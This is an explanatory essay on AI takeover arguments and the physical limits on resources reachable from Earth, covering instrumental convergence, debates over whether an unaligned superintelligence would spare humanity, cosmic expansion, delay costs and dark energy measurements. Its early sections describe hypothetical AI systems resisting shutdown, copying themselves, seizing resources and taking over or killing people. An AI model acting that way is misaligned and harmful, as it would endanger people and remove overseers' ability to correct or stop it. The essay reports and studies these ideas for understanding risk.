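# Physical limits on reachable resources and what they imply about AI takeover

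## The question and the ideas it rests on

Physics limits how much matter and energy any civilisation that starts on Earth can ever reach, because space keeps expanding and nothing travels faster than light. The limit is very large. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a light signal leaving Earth today could reach about 20 billion galaxies. Figures like this appear in a debate about what would happen to humans if AI systems far more capable than any person gained control of the world. People on each side mostly accept the same astronomy but draw opposite conclusions from it.

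One side says that the solar system is huge, so a superintelligent AI (one that far exceeds every human at reasoning and planning) will leave Earth alone. The physicist Frank Tipler (2015) argues in *AI's Will Save Us All* that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs have the whole universe to expand into, so they "will leave the Earth, and never look back". TelecomTV's *Moonshot* reports a keynote in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber likewise said that most resources are in space and that Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The blogger Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), is more cautious. He proposes speeding up the development of space to reduce competition between humans and AIs over scarce resources, which assumes that they might compete until then.

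The other side says that such an AI will use everything, including Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, asks why the AI would not simply mine asteroids. He answers that an indifferent AI does not have to choose, because it can take the asteroids, the Sun and the biosphere, so long as each yields more energy than it takes to collect. It could also kill everyone on Earth without touching the planet. If it built a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing most of its light, Earth would freeze. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same argument about sunlight alone in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

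### Takeover, unaligned AI and instrumental convergence

An AI is unaligned, or misaligned, when its goals differ from what its developers and people in general want. These goals need not be hostile, and the usual examples in this literature are harmless, such as calculating the digits of pi or making paperclips.

An AI takeover happens when unaligned AI systems, against human wishes, gain effectively all power over Earth and anything launched from it. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a narrower definition. It excludes cases in which AIs acquire their power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals, and cases in which digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power. Under either definition, a takeover can happen without anyone dying.

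Resources may give an AI a reason to seize power, and they bear on what it would do with people once it had succeeded. Both points depend on a claim that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for the First AGI Conference in March 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources.

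His standard example is a chess-playing robot. In a talk at the conference, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that unless its makers designed it very carefully, such a robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It would need no malice to do this, because it can't play chess once it is switched off, and more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) would let it play more chess or play it better. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the resource drive to a conditional: if the goal is good chess and more resources make for better chess, then try to get more resources. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. People worry about the talk's further claim that the system has no prior reason to care whom it hurts along the way.

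The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name and a more careful form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which paired two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself bring benevolence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a human-like urge. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

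Bostrom argued that an AI without rivals could still have reason to acquire far more than the hardware it needs to run its own mind. People pile up wealth far beyond their needs partly for status, mates and influence, and such an AI would lack those motives, but it would have other uses for resources. With mature technology, it could turn raw matter and energy into more computers, to think faster or for longer, or into backups and defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Once it could build self-replicating probes, spacecraft that copy themselves from material they find on arrival, acquiring more would take so little effort that even a marginal benefit would justify it. He concluded that nobody can safely assume that an AI with a goal as innocent as computing pi would keep its activities clear of human interests. A footnote adds that human beings might be threats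 to it and "certainly constitute physical resources".

These arguments are theoretical. They concern an agent that pursues its goals consistently, and Omohundro's grounds for expecting consistency come from economics. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each trade and end up where it started, so others can exploit it. Bostrom relied less on this point, noting that an agent loses little by being somewhat incoherent if it expects to meet no clever exploiter. He also named conditions under which the resource claim weakens. An agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it takes too many resources, and an agent that arrives late may find that others already hold everything within reach. He acknowledged that other superintelligent agents complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet understands well.

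The thesis therefore implies that an AI has a reason to take Earth's resources, but it doesn't establish how strong that reason is compared with any others the AI may have.

### Survival and the rest of the universe

People often conflate two questions about an AI takeover. One is whether the people now on Earth would survive it. The other is who would get the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in practice reach and use.

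The answers can differ, as in the future described in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, where humanity survives and even flourishes within the resources that the AIs allot to it but never regains control of the rest. Greenblatt also takes such outcomes seriously. He puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25 per cent if a takeover happens, and adds that a takeover without extinction would still leave humans without power and probably make the long-run future much worse.

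People disagree about how much each question matters. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares conceded that he could not rule out with high confidence that humanity would end up with a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He had not thought hard about it because the fate of the endowment mattered so much more to him. One commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that warning such people of near-certain death would mislead them if death is not near-certain, just as a climate campaigner would mislead people by saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares answered that he meant the warning literally, and that he doubted most people would, on reflection, care mainly about themselves and their loved ones.

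The more resources the universe holds, the smaller the share an AI would give up by leaving people a planet, which seems to improve humanity's chances of survival. But humanity would also lose more if it survived but got only that planet.

### A ladder of power

The quantities in the dispute span more than thirty powers of ten, so it helps to place them on a scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified technological civilisations by the power, or energy per second, that they could draw from the starlight available to them on a planet, around a star or across a galaxy. Ord extended the scale upwards to what he calls the affectable universe, the region that a light signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach, and downwards to Mesopotamia at the dawn of writing, which he estimates used about 10⁸ watts. He put humanity's use at about 12 trillion watts, but it is now closer to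 20 trillion.

| Source of power | Watts | Sunlight reaching Earth, as a share of this |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | about 2 × 10¹³ | (10,000 times as much) |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |

The figures for stars and galaxies are upper bounds on the energy a civilisation could get from starlight, because they count all of it. They exclude any energy it might get from matter by other means.

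Ord regards Kardashev's levels as natural stopping points because using up one level seems considerably easier than moving to the next. The Sun's whole output is two billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth, and all of that extra power is inside the solar system, minutes away at the speed of light. The next step, a further factor of a hundred billion, requires crossing interstellar space. So the Sun matters more than the galaxies do for the survival of people on Earth, because an AI could enclose it early and Earth depends on its light. The higher levels mainly affect who gets the endowment.

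### Fractions and absolute amounts

A loss can look negligible or enormous depending on whether we state it as a share of the total or in its own units. Ord gives the example of a civilisation that delays setting out into space. For each year it waits, cosmic expansion carries about three galaxies permanently out of its reach, or thousands of stars every second. As a share of everything reachable, that is about one part in five billion. Ord thinks the share is what matters for most purposes. He reasons that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster by even one part in five billion.

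Earth's sunlight can also be seen as large or small, since it is ten thousand times the power humanity uses but half a billionth of the Sun's output. People who expect an AI to leave Earth alone point to how small that fraction is. Others, who expect it to take everything, reply that the fraction is still 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and that an agent that needs power would have a use for this power too.

Suppose an AI values each unit of resources as much as the last, and count everything it could ever acquire as worth 1. Let *f* be the fraction it must give up to keep people alive, and let *w* be the value it places on their survival, on the same scale. It spares them if *w* is greater than *f*. If *f* is one billionth and *w* is one millionth, the AI spares them, since *w* is a thousand times larger than *f*. If *w* is exactly zero, it does not spare them however small *f* is, unless it gets something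 in return.

Because the fraction of resources at stake is so small, a very slight preference for sparing humans would be enough, but the AI would still need to have that preference. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote a long reply to Soares, considered this the crux. He estimated that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so he expected even very slight preferences about humanity to matter more. Those preferences could also be negative, and an AI that slightly disliked people would have a reason to kill them whether or not it needed the resources.

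### Three positions

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would most likely consume Earth for its resources in pursuit of its own goals and wipe out humanity in the process. Tipler argues that AIs would have no reason for violence against people on Earth because so many resources lie beyond it. Greenblatt and Christiano argue that unaligned AIs could well take control and keep nearly the whole universe for themselves, possibly killing a great many people in the process. But they think the AIs would more likely than not leave some of humanity alive, because doing so would take almost none of their resources.

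## How much of the universe can still be reached

Nearly every galaxy outside our own small group is moving away from us because the space in between is stretching. A light signal or spacecraft sent to one of them has to cross today's distance plus whatever the expansion adds on the way. Because the expansion is speeding up, most galaxies are already permanently out of reach, and more become unreachable every year. If it were slowing down, a traveller with enough time could reach any galaxy.

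### Why the reach is finite

Cosmologists describe the stretching with the scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. It equals 1 now, was close to 0 just after the Big Bang 13.8 billion years ago, and will equal 2 when distant galaxies are twice as far apart as they are now. But gravity keeps the solar system, the Milky Way and clusters of galaxies at roughly their present sizes while the gaps between clusters grow.

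A galaxy's comoving distance is its actual distance at some moment divided by the scale factor at that moment. It measures distance on a grid that stretches along with space. A far galaxy hardly moves on this grid, so we can label it once, with its distance today, and ask how much of the grid light can still cross.

In a short time dt, light covers a distance c dt, where c is the speed of light. By then the grid has stretched by a factor a(t), so light advances only c dt/a(t) along it. Adding up all these steps gives the greatest comoving distance that light leaving now can ever cover:

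r = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to infinity

Whether this sum is finite depends on how fast a(t) grows. In the standard cosmological model, dark energy (whatever makes the expansion accelerate) keeps the same density as space grows. The expansion therefore approaches an exponential pattern in which, by Ord's figures, all large distances double every 12 billion years. If this pattern already held, light would cross about 8.7 billion light years of the grid in the next 12 billion years, and the distance would halve in each 12 billion years after that. These distances add up to twice the first one, about 17.3 billion light years. The true limit is a little smaller, 16.5 billion light years, because space is currently expanding slightly faster, in proportion to its size, than it eventually will.

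Without dark energy the sum would have no limit. In a flat universe containing only matter, a(t) grows as t^(2/3), and the distance that light has covered on the grid grows as t^(1/3), which is slow but never levels off. Davis (2026), in *The Expanding Universe*, an encyclopedia chapter on cosmology, computes distances and horizons with an integral over the scale factor instead of time, and this form makes the difference plain. Write H₀ for today's expansion rate, and Ωm and ΩΛ for the shares of matter and dark energy in today's total density. Leaving out a trace of radiation, the integral is

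r = (c/H₀) ∫ da / √(Ωm a + ΩΛ a⁴), from a = 1 to infinity

When a is large, the dark energy term dominates and the integrand falls as 1/a², so the integral converges. Without that term, the integrand falls only as 1/√a and the integral grows without bound. Ord takes c/H₀ to be 14.4 billion light years, with shares of 0.308 for matter and 0.692 for dark energy. The integral is then about 1.146, and multiplying it by c/H₀ gives 16.5 billion light years.

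A limit of this kind can exist even if the expansion stays slower than exponential, since the sum also converges if a(t) grows as t². Davis's condition that the expansion must become at least exponential is therefore stricter than necessary. Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, also found a finite reach for rockets under some weaker forms of dark energy. Dark energy therefore doesn't have to be exactly constant for a limit to exist, but the size of the limit would change if it varies, and recent surveys have found hints that it does.

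### The affectable universe

Cosmologists call the boundary at 16.5 billion light years our event horizon. They usually define it as the distance beyond which nothing happening now will ever become visible from Earth. Ord noticed that the same distance also limits what we can influence, and that the region inside it apparently had no official name, so he proposed "affectable universe".

This region is much smaller than the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Together, the radii of the two regions add up to 62.9 billion light years, the farthest that light can travel on the grid between the Big Bang and the infinite future. Light emitted just after the Big Bang has already covered about three quarters of that distance. A signal that left our location then could have reached about fifty times the volume that a signal leaving today can. The affectable universe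 is still shrinking, while the observable universe gains about 25 galaxies a year.

Ord estimated the number of galaxies within reach by multiplying the reachable volume by a recent estimate of galaxy density, 0.0009 galaxies per cube a million light years on a side. The result was 17.5 billion, which he rounded to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. The same density gives about 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe, so less than 5 per cent of them are still within reach. He puts the number of stars in the affectable universe between 10²¹ and 10²³, with an average mass half that of the Sun. The contents are much less certain than the radius because galaxies vary enormously in size and astronomers may have missed a great many faint ones.

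Other cosmologists have located the same boundary by redshift, which they can measure more directly than distance. Expansion stretches light on its way to us, and a galaxy has redshift z if the wavelengths of its light have grown by a factor of 1 + z. Gott, Jurić and colleagues, in *A Map of the Universe*, put what they call the outward limit of reachability at redshift 1.69, while Davis puts the event horizon at about 1.8. The figures differ because Gott's group assumed that matter makes up 27 per cent of the total density and Davis assumed 30 per cent. A larger share of matter moves the horizon to a higher redshift.

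Gott and colleagues put the reachable distance at 4.74 billion parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years), or about 15.5 billion light years. That is a billion light years less than Ord's figure, mainly because they used a higher value for today's expansion rate. *Issues on the cosmological constant* gives 5.1 billion parsecs, or 16.6 billion light years, and a redshift of 1.8. The estimates of the radius therefore differ by about 7 per cent and those of the volume by roughly 20 per cent, much less than the uncertainty about the number of stars. Gott's group estimated that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, near the bottom of Ord's range.

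Astronomers routinely photograph galaxies beyond this boundary. Davis notes that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of a tiny patch of sky, have already crossed it. We see them by light they gave off billions of years ago, but nothing we send now will ever reach them.

### Galaxies that recede faster than light

The limit of what can be reached lies beyond the Hubble sphere, whose edge is 14.4 billion light years away. The speed at which a galaxy recedes is proportional to its distance, and at that edge it equals the speed of light. Because nothing travels faster than light, people often wrongly conclude that everything farther away must be invisible and out of reach. *Expanding Confusion*, by Davis and Lineweaver, collects examples of this error and related ones from textbooks, popular books by astrophysicists and research papers.

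The error comes from treating recession as motion through space. A distant galaxy is nearly at rest relative to its surroundings, and no observer there would see it overtake a beam of light. The space between it and us is expanding, and relativity sets no limit on how fast a large enough distance can grow.

A galaxy 15.5 billion light years away recedes at about 1.08 times the speed of light, but light that leaves Earth today can still reach it. At first the distance between the light and the galaxy grows, because expansion adds more than a light year to it each year. However, the light keeps advancing along the grid, and the distance at which recession reaches light speed is also growing, from 14.4 billion light years now towards 17.3 billion in the far future. Once the light is closer to the galaxy than this threshold, the remaining distance shrinks until the light arrives.

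Davis and Lineweaver describe the same process for light traveling toward us. Light that reaches us today from the first five billion years or so after the Big Bang was at first getting farther from us, until the growing Hubble sphere overtook it. By the time of their paper, astronomers had observed hundreds of galaxies that are receding faster than light.

About a third of the galaxies in the affectable universe lie between 14.4 and 16.5 billion light years away, so setting the limit at 14.4 billion would understate the endowment by about a third.

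### How much depends on speed

Only light can reach the full 16.5 billion light years. A spacecraft travelling at a constant fraction F of light speed covers F times as much distance on the grid as light does in the same time, so its maximum range is F times as large. The number of galaxies within reach depends on the volume of a sphere with that radius, so it is proportional to F³. At 80 per cent of light speed, a civilisation could reach about half of the affectable galaxies, and at 10 per cent about a thousandth of them, or some 20 million.

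This rule stops working at very low speeds. Ord explains that below about 2 per cent of light speed, the reachable region has a radius of less than about 300 million light years, and its contents depend heavily on how galaxies are distributed around the starting point. Below about 0.2 per cent, a craft leaving our position may not escape the Milky Way.

A spacecraft also needs thrust to maintain a constant speed, because the expansion of the universe reduces the momentum of anything that coasts. Light loses momentum through redshift without slowing down, but a coasting spacecraft slows relative to the galaxies it passes. Heyl shows that the craft's momentum is inversely proportional to the scale factor, so it halves when distances double. If a probe leaves now at 50 per cent of light speed, it will be passing galaxies at only about 28 per cent when distances have doubled, about 11 billion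 years from now. A probe that leaves at 99 per cent will still be travelling at 96 per cent, because a craft close to light speed can lose half its momentum with little change in speed.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how far probes would get if they are launched straight at their targets and never accelerated again. Probes launched at 50, 80 and 99 per cent of light speed would reach 1.24, 2.33 and 4.09 billion parsecs. The table gives these distances in light years, alongside the reach of craft that hold their speed, which is scaled from Ord's figures.

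| Speed, as a share of light speed | Radius if sustained (billion light years) | Galaxies if sustained | Radius if coasting (billion light years) | Galaxies if coasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3 | about 2 billion | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 13.2 | about 10 billion | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 16.3 | about 19 billion | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

The two sets of galaxy counts differ by a factor of nearly 20 for probes travelling at half of light speed and nearly 5 at 99 per cent. Coasting explains only part of this difference. It roughly halves the radius the slowest probes can reach, which cuts the reachable volume by a factor of about seven, but it reduces the radius for the fastest probes by only an eighth.

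Much of the remaining difference comes from what counts as a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg used Gott and colleagues' figure of 170 billion "bright" galaxies in the observable universe, while Ord used 400 billion galaxies of all kinds. A galaxy counted as bright if it emitted at least about three quarters as much blue light as the Milky Way. The galaxies this excludes are mostly small, so the estimates differ less in resources than in number of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg also used the same older cosmological values as Gott's group, which make the affectable region about a fifth smaller.

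Ord suggests that a civilisation could improve on the coasting figures by breaking the journey into shorter trips and accelerating again at the start of each. Neighbouring galaxies are typically millions of light years apart, so the stops would take up little of the total time and the average speed would stay close to the top speed. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer direct flights, on the grounds that a zigzag from galaxy to galaxy wastes time while expansion carries targets away. A long coast also makes stopping at the far end easier, because it slows the craft without using fuel.

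A rocket that never stops accelerating does even better. Heyl calculated that a crew who felt a constant push equal to Earth's gravity would come so close to light speed that they could cover 99 per cent of the maximum distance in about a century by their own clocks. Roughly 11 billion years would pass at home on the outward leg. He did not address where the fuel would come from, so this shows only that the travellers' lifespan is no obstacle.

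The limit is much tighter if the craft has to return, or even report back. Heyl gives a maximum redshift of 0.65 for a round trip, compared with 1.7 for a one-way trip. Ord puts the point of no return at 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe, and the sphere inside it holds about 2 billion galaxies. A civilisation could settle the other nine tenths of the galaxies in the affectable universe, but no report from them would ever reach its home galaxy.

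Most of these journeys would end while stars are still shining. At light speed, or any constant fraction of it, a civilisation would arrive at half of its reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, at 90 per cent within 60 billion and at 99 per cent within 100 billion. The smallest red dwarfs last for trillions of years and new stars will still be forming then, although many of today's stars will have burnt out.

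### What a delay costs

The affectable universe currently shrinks by one light year in radius every year. The radius is 16.5 billion light years, and volume changes three times as fast as radius in proportion, which is where the figure of one part in 5 billion a year comes from. Ord extends the calculation to longer delays:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
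| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

A civilisation could wait 50 million years and lose only 1 per cent of what it could reach. These percentages are almost the same for any travel speed above about 2 per cent of light speed, because a slower civilisation starts with a smaller reachable sphere and loses the same proportion of it. The main exception is the last row, because slower craft lose access to other galaxies sooner, after about 80 billion years at 2 per cent of light speed.

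The last row shows when travel between groups of galaxies becomes impossible. In 150 billion years, distances between groups will have grown about 2,750-fold, and light leaving our group then will only ever reach places that are now within 6.3 million light years. Even the nearest other group is farther away than that, so only the Local Group will still be reachable. It consists of the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies bound to it by gravity, compared with the 20 billion galaxies within reach today.

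Gravity can keep very little matter bound together against the expansion of the universe. Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003) estimated in *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* that an object with the mass of a trillion Suns can keep matter bound to it out to just over three million light years, and that this distance grows only with the cube root of the mass. The nearest large cluster, Virgo, is 50 million light years away. Nagamine and Loeb (2003) simulated our surroundings in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* and found that the Local Group did not stay bound to Virgo. They expect the Milky Way to merge with its neighbour Andromeda, and the merged galaxy to be the only one left inside our horizon after about 100 billion years.

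Estimates of the date vary. *The Asymptotic Structure of Space-Time* gives 120 billion years for a large cluster and 180 billion for a smaller group like ours, while Ord reached 150 billion using more recent values for dark energy. The difference hardly matters for a civilisation that sets out in the next few billion years.

Ord uses this point to divide the history of the universe into an era of connection and an era of isolation. During the first, an ambitious civilisation has a reason to move quickly, and its settlements can still influence one another. Neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange messages hundreds of times, but a war or a destructive ideology could also spread between them. In the second era, each settlement is on its own, with trillions of years of starlight ahead of it. A disaster in one place can no longer harm the rest, and nobody elsewhere can correct a settlement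 whose aims have drifted. The settlements must therefore establish anything they are to have in common before the era of connection ends.

### Absolute and relative loss

People who hear that three galaxies become unreachable every year may conclude that a civilisation has to hurry. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the best-known statement of how much is lost through delay in absolute terms, but it counts the energy that stars radiate unused into empty space, not the galaxies that become unreachable. The estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, our own neighbourhood of galaxies, which Bostrom took to contain about 10¹³ stars.

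In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom assumed that mature technology could use each star's resources to perform 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. At those rates, the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated human lives each century, so every second of delay in colonizing them forgoes about 10²⁹ possible lives. Even with no simulated people and only ten billion ordinary humans living around each star, the loss would exceed 10¹³ lives per second.

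Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of permanent failure should take priority over the fastest possible technological progress, even though these numbers, read alone, seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades, so the chance of ever settling space matters far more than the date. He calculated that, for someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, cutting that risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

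Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts a different loss but also concludes that safety is worth a wait of millions of years. He judges a delay by the share of reachable galaxies that recede out of reach in the meantime. Waiting can be justified if it leads to faster ships, a better chance of success or better use of each galaxy. On his figures, a one per cent improvement in any of these is worth a delay of about 50 million years.

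The starlight that burns away in the meantime may matter less than Bostrom's opening pages suggest. According to Ord, less than a thousandth of the mass of stars will ever leave them as light, so if a civilisation can use a fair part of the remaining mass, the light it missed while waiting will be a small loss by comparison. If it can only collect starlight, the loss is more serious.

The conclusion also depends on whose welfare counts. Bostrom considers people who care only about those who already exist or will exist anyway, and see no loss in a possible person never being born. For them, a long delay could be very bad, because everyone now alive might die of old age before the benefits arrived. They would have to weigh speed against safety, whereas someone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives would always choose safety.

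These comparisons can be made in shares of the endowment because a better chance of success, a faster ship and an earlier start each multiply the same total, which cancels out. The total does matter when the benefit of waiting has a fixed size. For example, an AI that considered waiting a year for the sake of the people on one planet would have to decide whether they were worth losing about three galaxies.

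## What could enlarge or shrink the total

The figure of 20 billion reachable galaxies depends on dark energy keeping the same density for ever and on no other civilisation claiming the galaxies first. Recent surveys have cast some doubt on the first assumption, and a statistical argument about alien life suggests that the second is badly wrong.

### Dark energy and the number w

Cosmologists describe each ingredient of the universe by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. Ordinary matter has a w of 0, radiation 1/3, and constant dark energy −1. An ingredient's density is proportional to a^(−3(1+w)), where a is the scale factor, so w determines how fast it thins out as space expands. Matter's density falls in inverse proportion to the volume of space, while the density of constant dark energy stays the same. Dark energy with w slightly above −1 would thin slowly, and with w below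 −1 it would become denser.

In the formula for the greatest distance light can cover, only the dark energy term under the square root changes, from a⁴ in the standard model to a^(1−3w). For large a, the integrand then falls as a^(−(1−3w)/2), so the integral converges to a finite distance only if w is below −1/3. Dark energy must also have w below −1/3 to speed up the expansion once it dominates.

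Ord expects "roughly similar results" for any w between −1 and −1/3, since the expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies is ever reachable. But that number is quite sensitive to w. The table shows the integral for several constant values of w, using Ord's figures for the other inputs.

| Constant w | Greatest reach (billion light years) | Reachable galaxies, relative to the standard model | Age of the universe when our Local Group is cut off (years) |
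|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 14.3 | 0.65 | 86 billion |
| −1 | 16.5 | 1 | 150 billion |
| −0.9 | 19.4 | 1.6 | about 380 billion |
| −0.8 | 23.7 | 3 | about 2 trillion |
| −1/3 or above | no limit | no limit | never |

If w stayed above −1/3, a ray of light could eventually pass any number of galaxies. Ord doubts that this would make resources unlimited. Most matter will probably decay within some finite time, and travellers arriving later would almost everywhere find only stray electrons, positrons and low-energy photons, spread so thinly that collecting them might take more energy than they yield. An endless universe would also contain other civilisations, however rare, and their borders would limit each one to a finite region.

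If w stayed below −1, dark energy would grow denser until it overcame every force that holds things together. It would pull apart clusters, then galaxies, planets and finally atoms, and all distances would become infinite within a finite time, an event cosmologists call the Big Rip. If w were a constant −1.1, this would happen when the universe was about 130 billion years old. A civilisation would lose a third of its galaxies and, more seriously, the trillions of years of starlight that would otherwise follow its expansion.

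Dark energy might also be a field whose energy can fall below zero. In that case the expansion would stop and reverse, and the universe would end in a collapse, or Big Crunch. Galaxies would draw closer together during the contraction, which would make travel between them easier, but the collapse would limit how long any settlement could last. The total reachable resources would depend on how far ships could get before then.

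### The evidence as of late 2026

Astronomers infer w indirectly. *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (Mishra, 2026) explains that they measure distances, work out how fast space was expanding at different times, subtract the contribution of matter and attribute the remainder to dark energy. Most then fit the remainder with a simple formula, w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), in which w₀ is today's value and wₐ describes how much w has changed. Constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

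The distances come from three main sources. Sound waves in the early universe left a slight excess of galaxy pairs at one separation, which astronomers use as a standard length. Type Ia supernovae, a kind of exploding star, have nearly uniform brightness after correction for a few known effects, so astronomers can calculate their distance from how faint they look. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the hot early universe, determine the standard length and the amount of matter.

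The current doubts about whether dark energy is constant began with the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which has measured the ruler using millions of galaxies. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports no significant change in dark energy from DESI's data alone. A departure from constant dark energy appears when researchers combine those data with other measurements. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) reports a departure of 3.1σ when DESI's three-year results are combined with the microwave background. At 3σ, chance alone would produce a departure that large about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually require 5σ, or about one in 1.7 million, before claiming a discovery.

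Adding supernovae gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue. The highest value came from the Dark Energy Survey, and it fell to 3.2σ once researchers recalibrated the survey's supernovae. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merged that catalogue with an older one, Pantheon+, analysed all 2,884 supernovae in the same way, and got 3.3σ. Its Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra adjustable numbers, found only a weak preference for changing dark energy.

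In June 2026, the Dark Energy Survey published its own analysis of all six years of its data. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from supernovae, the galaxy ruler, the clustering of galaxies and the bending of their light by gravity. Quanta Magazine wrote in November that the survey's final results "don't quite fit" the leading theory (*What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026).

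| Data | Departure from constant dark energy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DESI three-year, microwave background | 3.1σ | Gialamas and colleagues |
| The same, with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8σ | Camilleri and colleagues |
| The same, with Union3 supernovae | 3.8σ | Camilleri and colleagues |
| The same, with Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 4.2σ, or 3.2σ after recalibration | Camilleri and colleagues |
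| The same, with the merged catalogue | 3.3σ | Camilleri and colleagues |
| Dark Energy Survey alone | 2.2σ | Abbott and colleagues |
| Dark Energy Survey, DESI | 2.3σ | Abbott and colleagues |
| Dark Energy Survey, DESI, microwave background | 3.0σ | Abbott and colleagues |

These eight results share much of their data, so they aren't independent confirmations. They do favor the same conclusion, and no single kind of measurement accounts for all of the evidence. When Abbott and colleagues left out each kind in turn, the significance stayed between 2.3σ and 3.2σ, and without supernovae it was 2.6σ. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) reanalyzed the DESI ruler and found 3.2σ to 3.4σ, depending on how it grouped the galaxies.

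The choice of formula matters too. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, tried five formulas for w with three supernova catalogues and got results between 2.1σ and 3.7σ. The result also depends on nearby supernovae. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, reports that removing 194 of them from a fit to DESI's first-year data eliminated nearly all the advantage of changing dark energy over constant dark energy. That could mean that dark energy changed recently, or that astronomers have slightly misjudged how nearby supernovae compare with distant ones.

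Specialists disagree about how seriously to take this evidence. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, said she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues 2026) reviews the same evidence and calls it "far from conclusive".

If the effect is real, it is evidence against a Big Rip. In the fit by Camilleri and colleagues, w₀ is −0.861 and wₐ is −0.60, so w rose past −1 about three and a half billion years ago and has kept rising since. Mishra stresses that a rip requires w to stay below −1 in the future, and that an apparent value below −1 may come from a wrong assumption about gravity or matter. If the fitted formula is extended into the future, w passes −1/3 when distances are about 1.9 times today's, and the limit on reachable galaxies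 disappears. But the formula is only a convenient summary of the past, and the data don't show that it will hold for the next ten billion years.

In June 2026, Lea reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* that astronomers had found the acceleration still under way, contrary to a stronger claim that it has already stopped. The fit by Camilleri and colleagues is consistent with this. Expansion accelerates if w times dark energy's share of the total density is below −1/3, and their figures give about −0.60. With the same share, today's w would have to be above about −0.48 for the acceleration to have ended.

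### The chance of a collapse

Gialamas calculates a 93.8 per cent probability that dark energy is heading for a negative minimum, which would eventually make the universe collapse. This figure applies only within one model, which he and his colleagues first fitted in 2025.

The model treats dark energy as a field that started almost at rest at the top of a hill. The expansion of space acts on it like friction and held it there for billions of years. As the expansion slowed, the field began to roll, and its energy density fell. The hill has the same shape as the one physicists use for the Higgs field, and its lowest point lies at an energy of

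V₀ − m⁴/4λ

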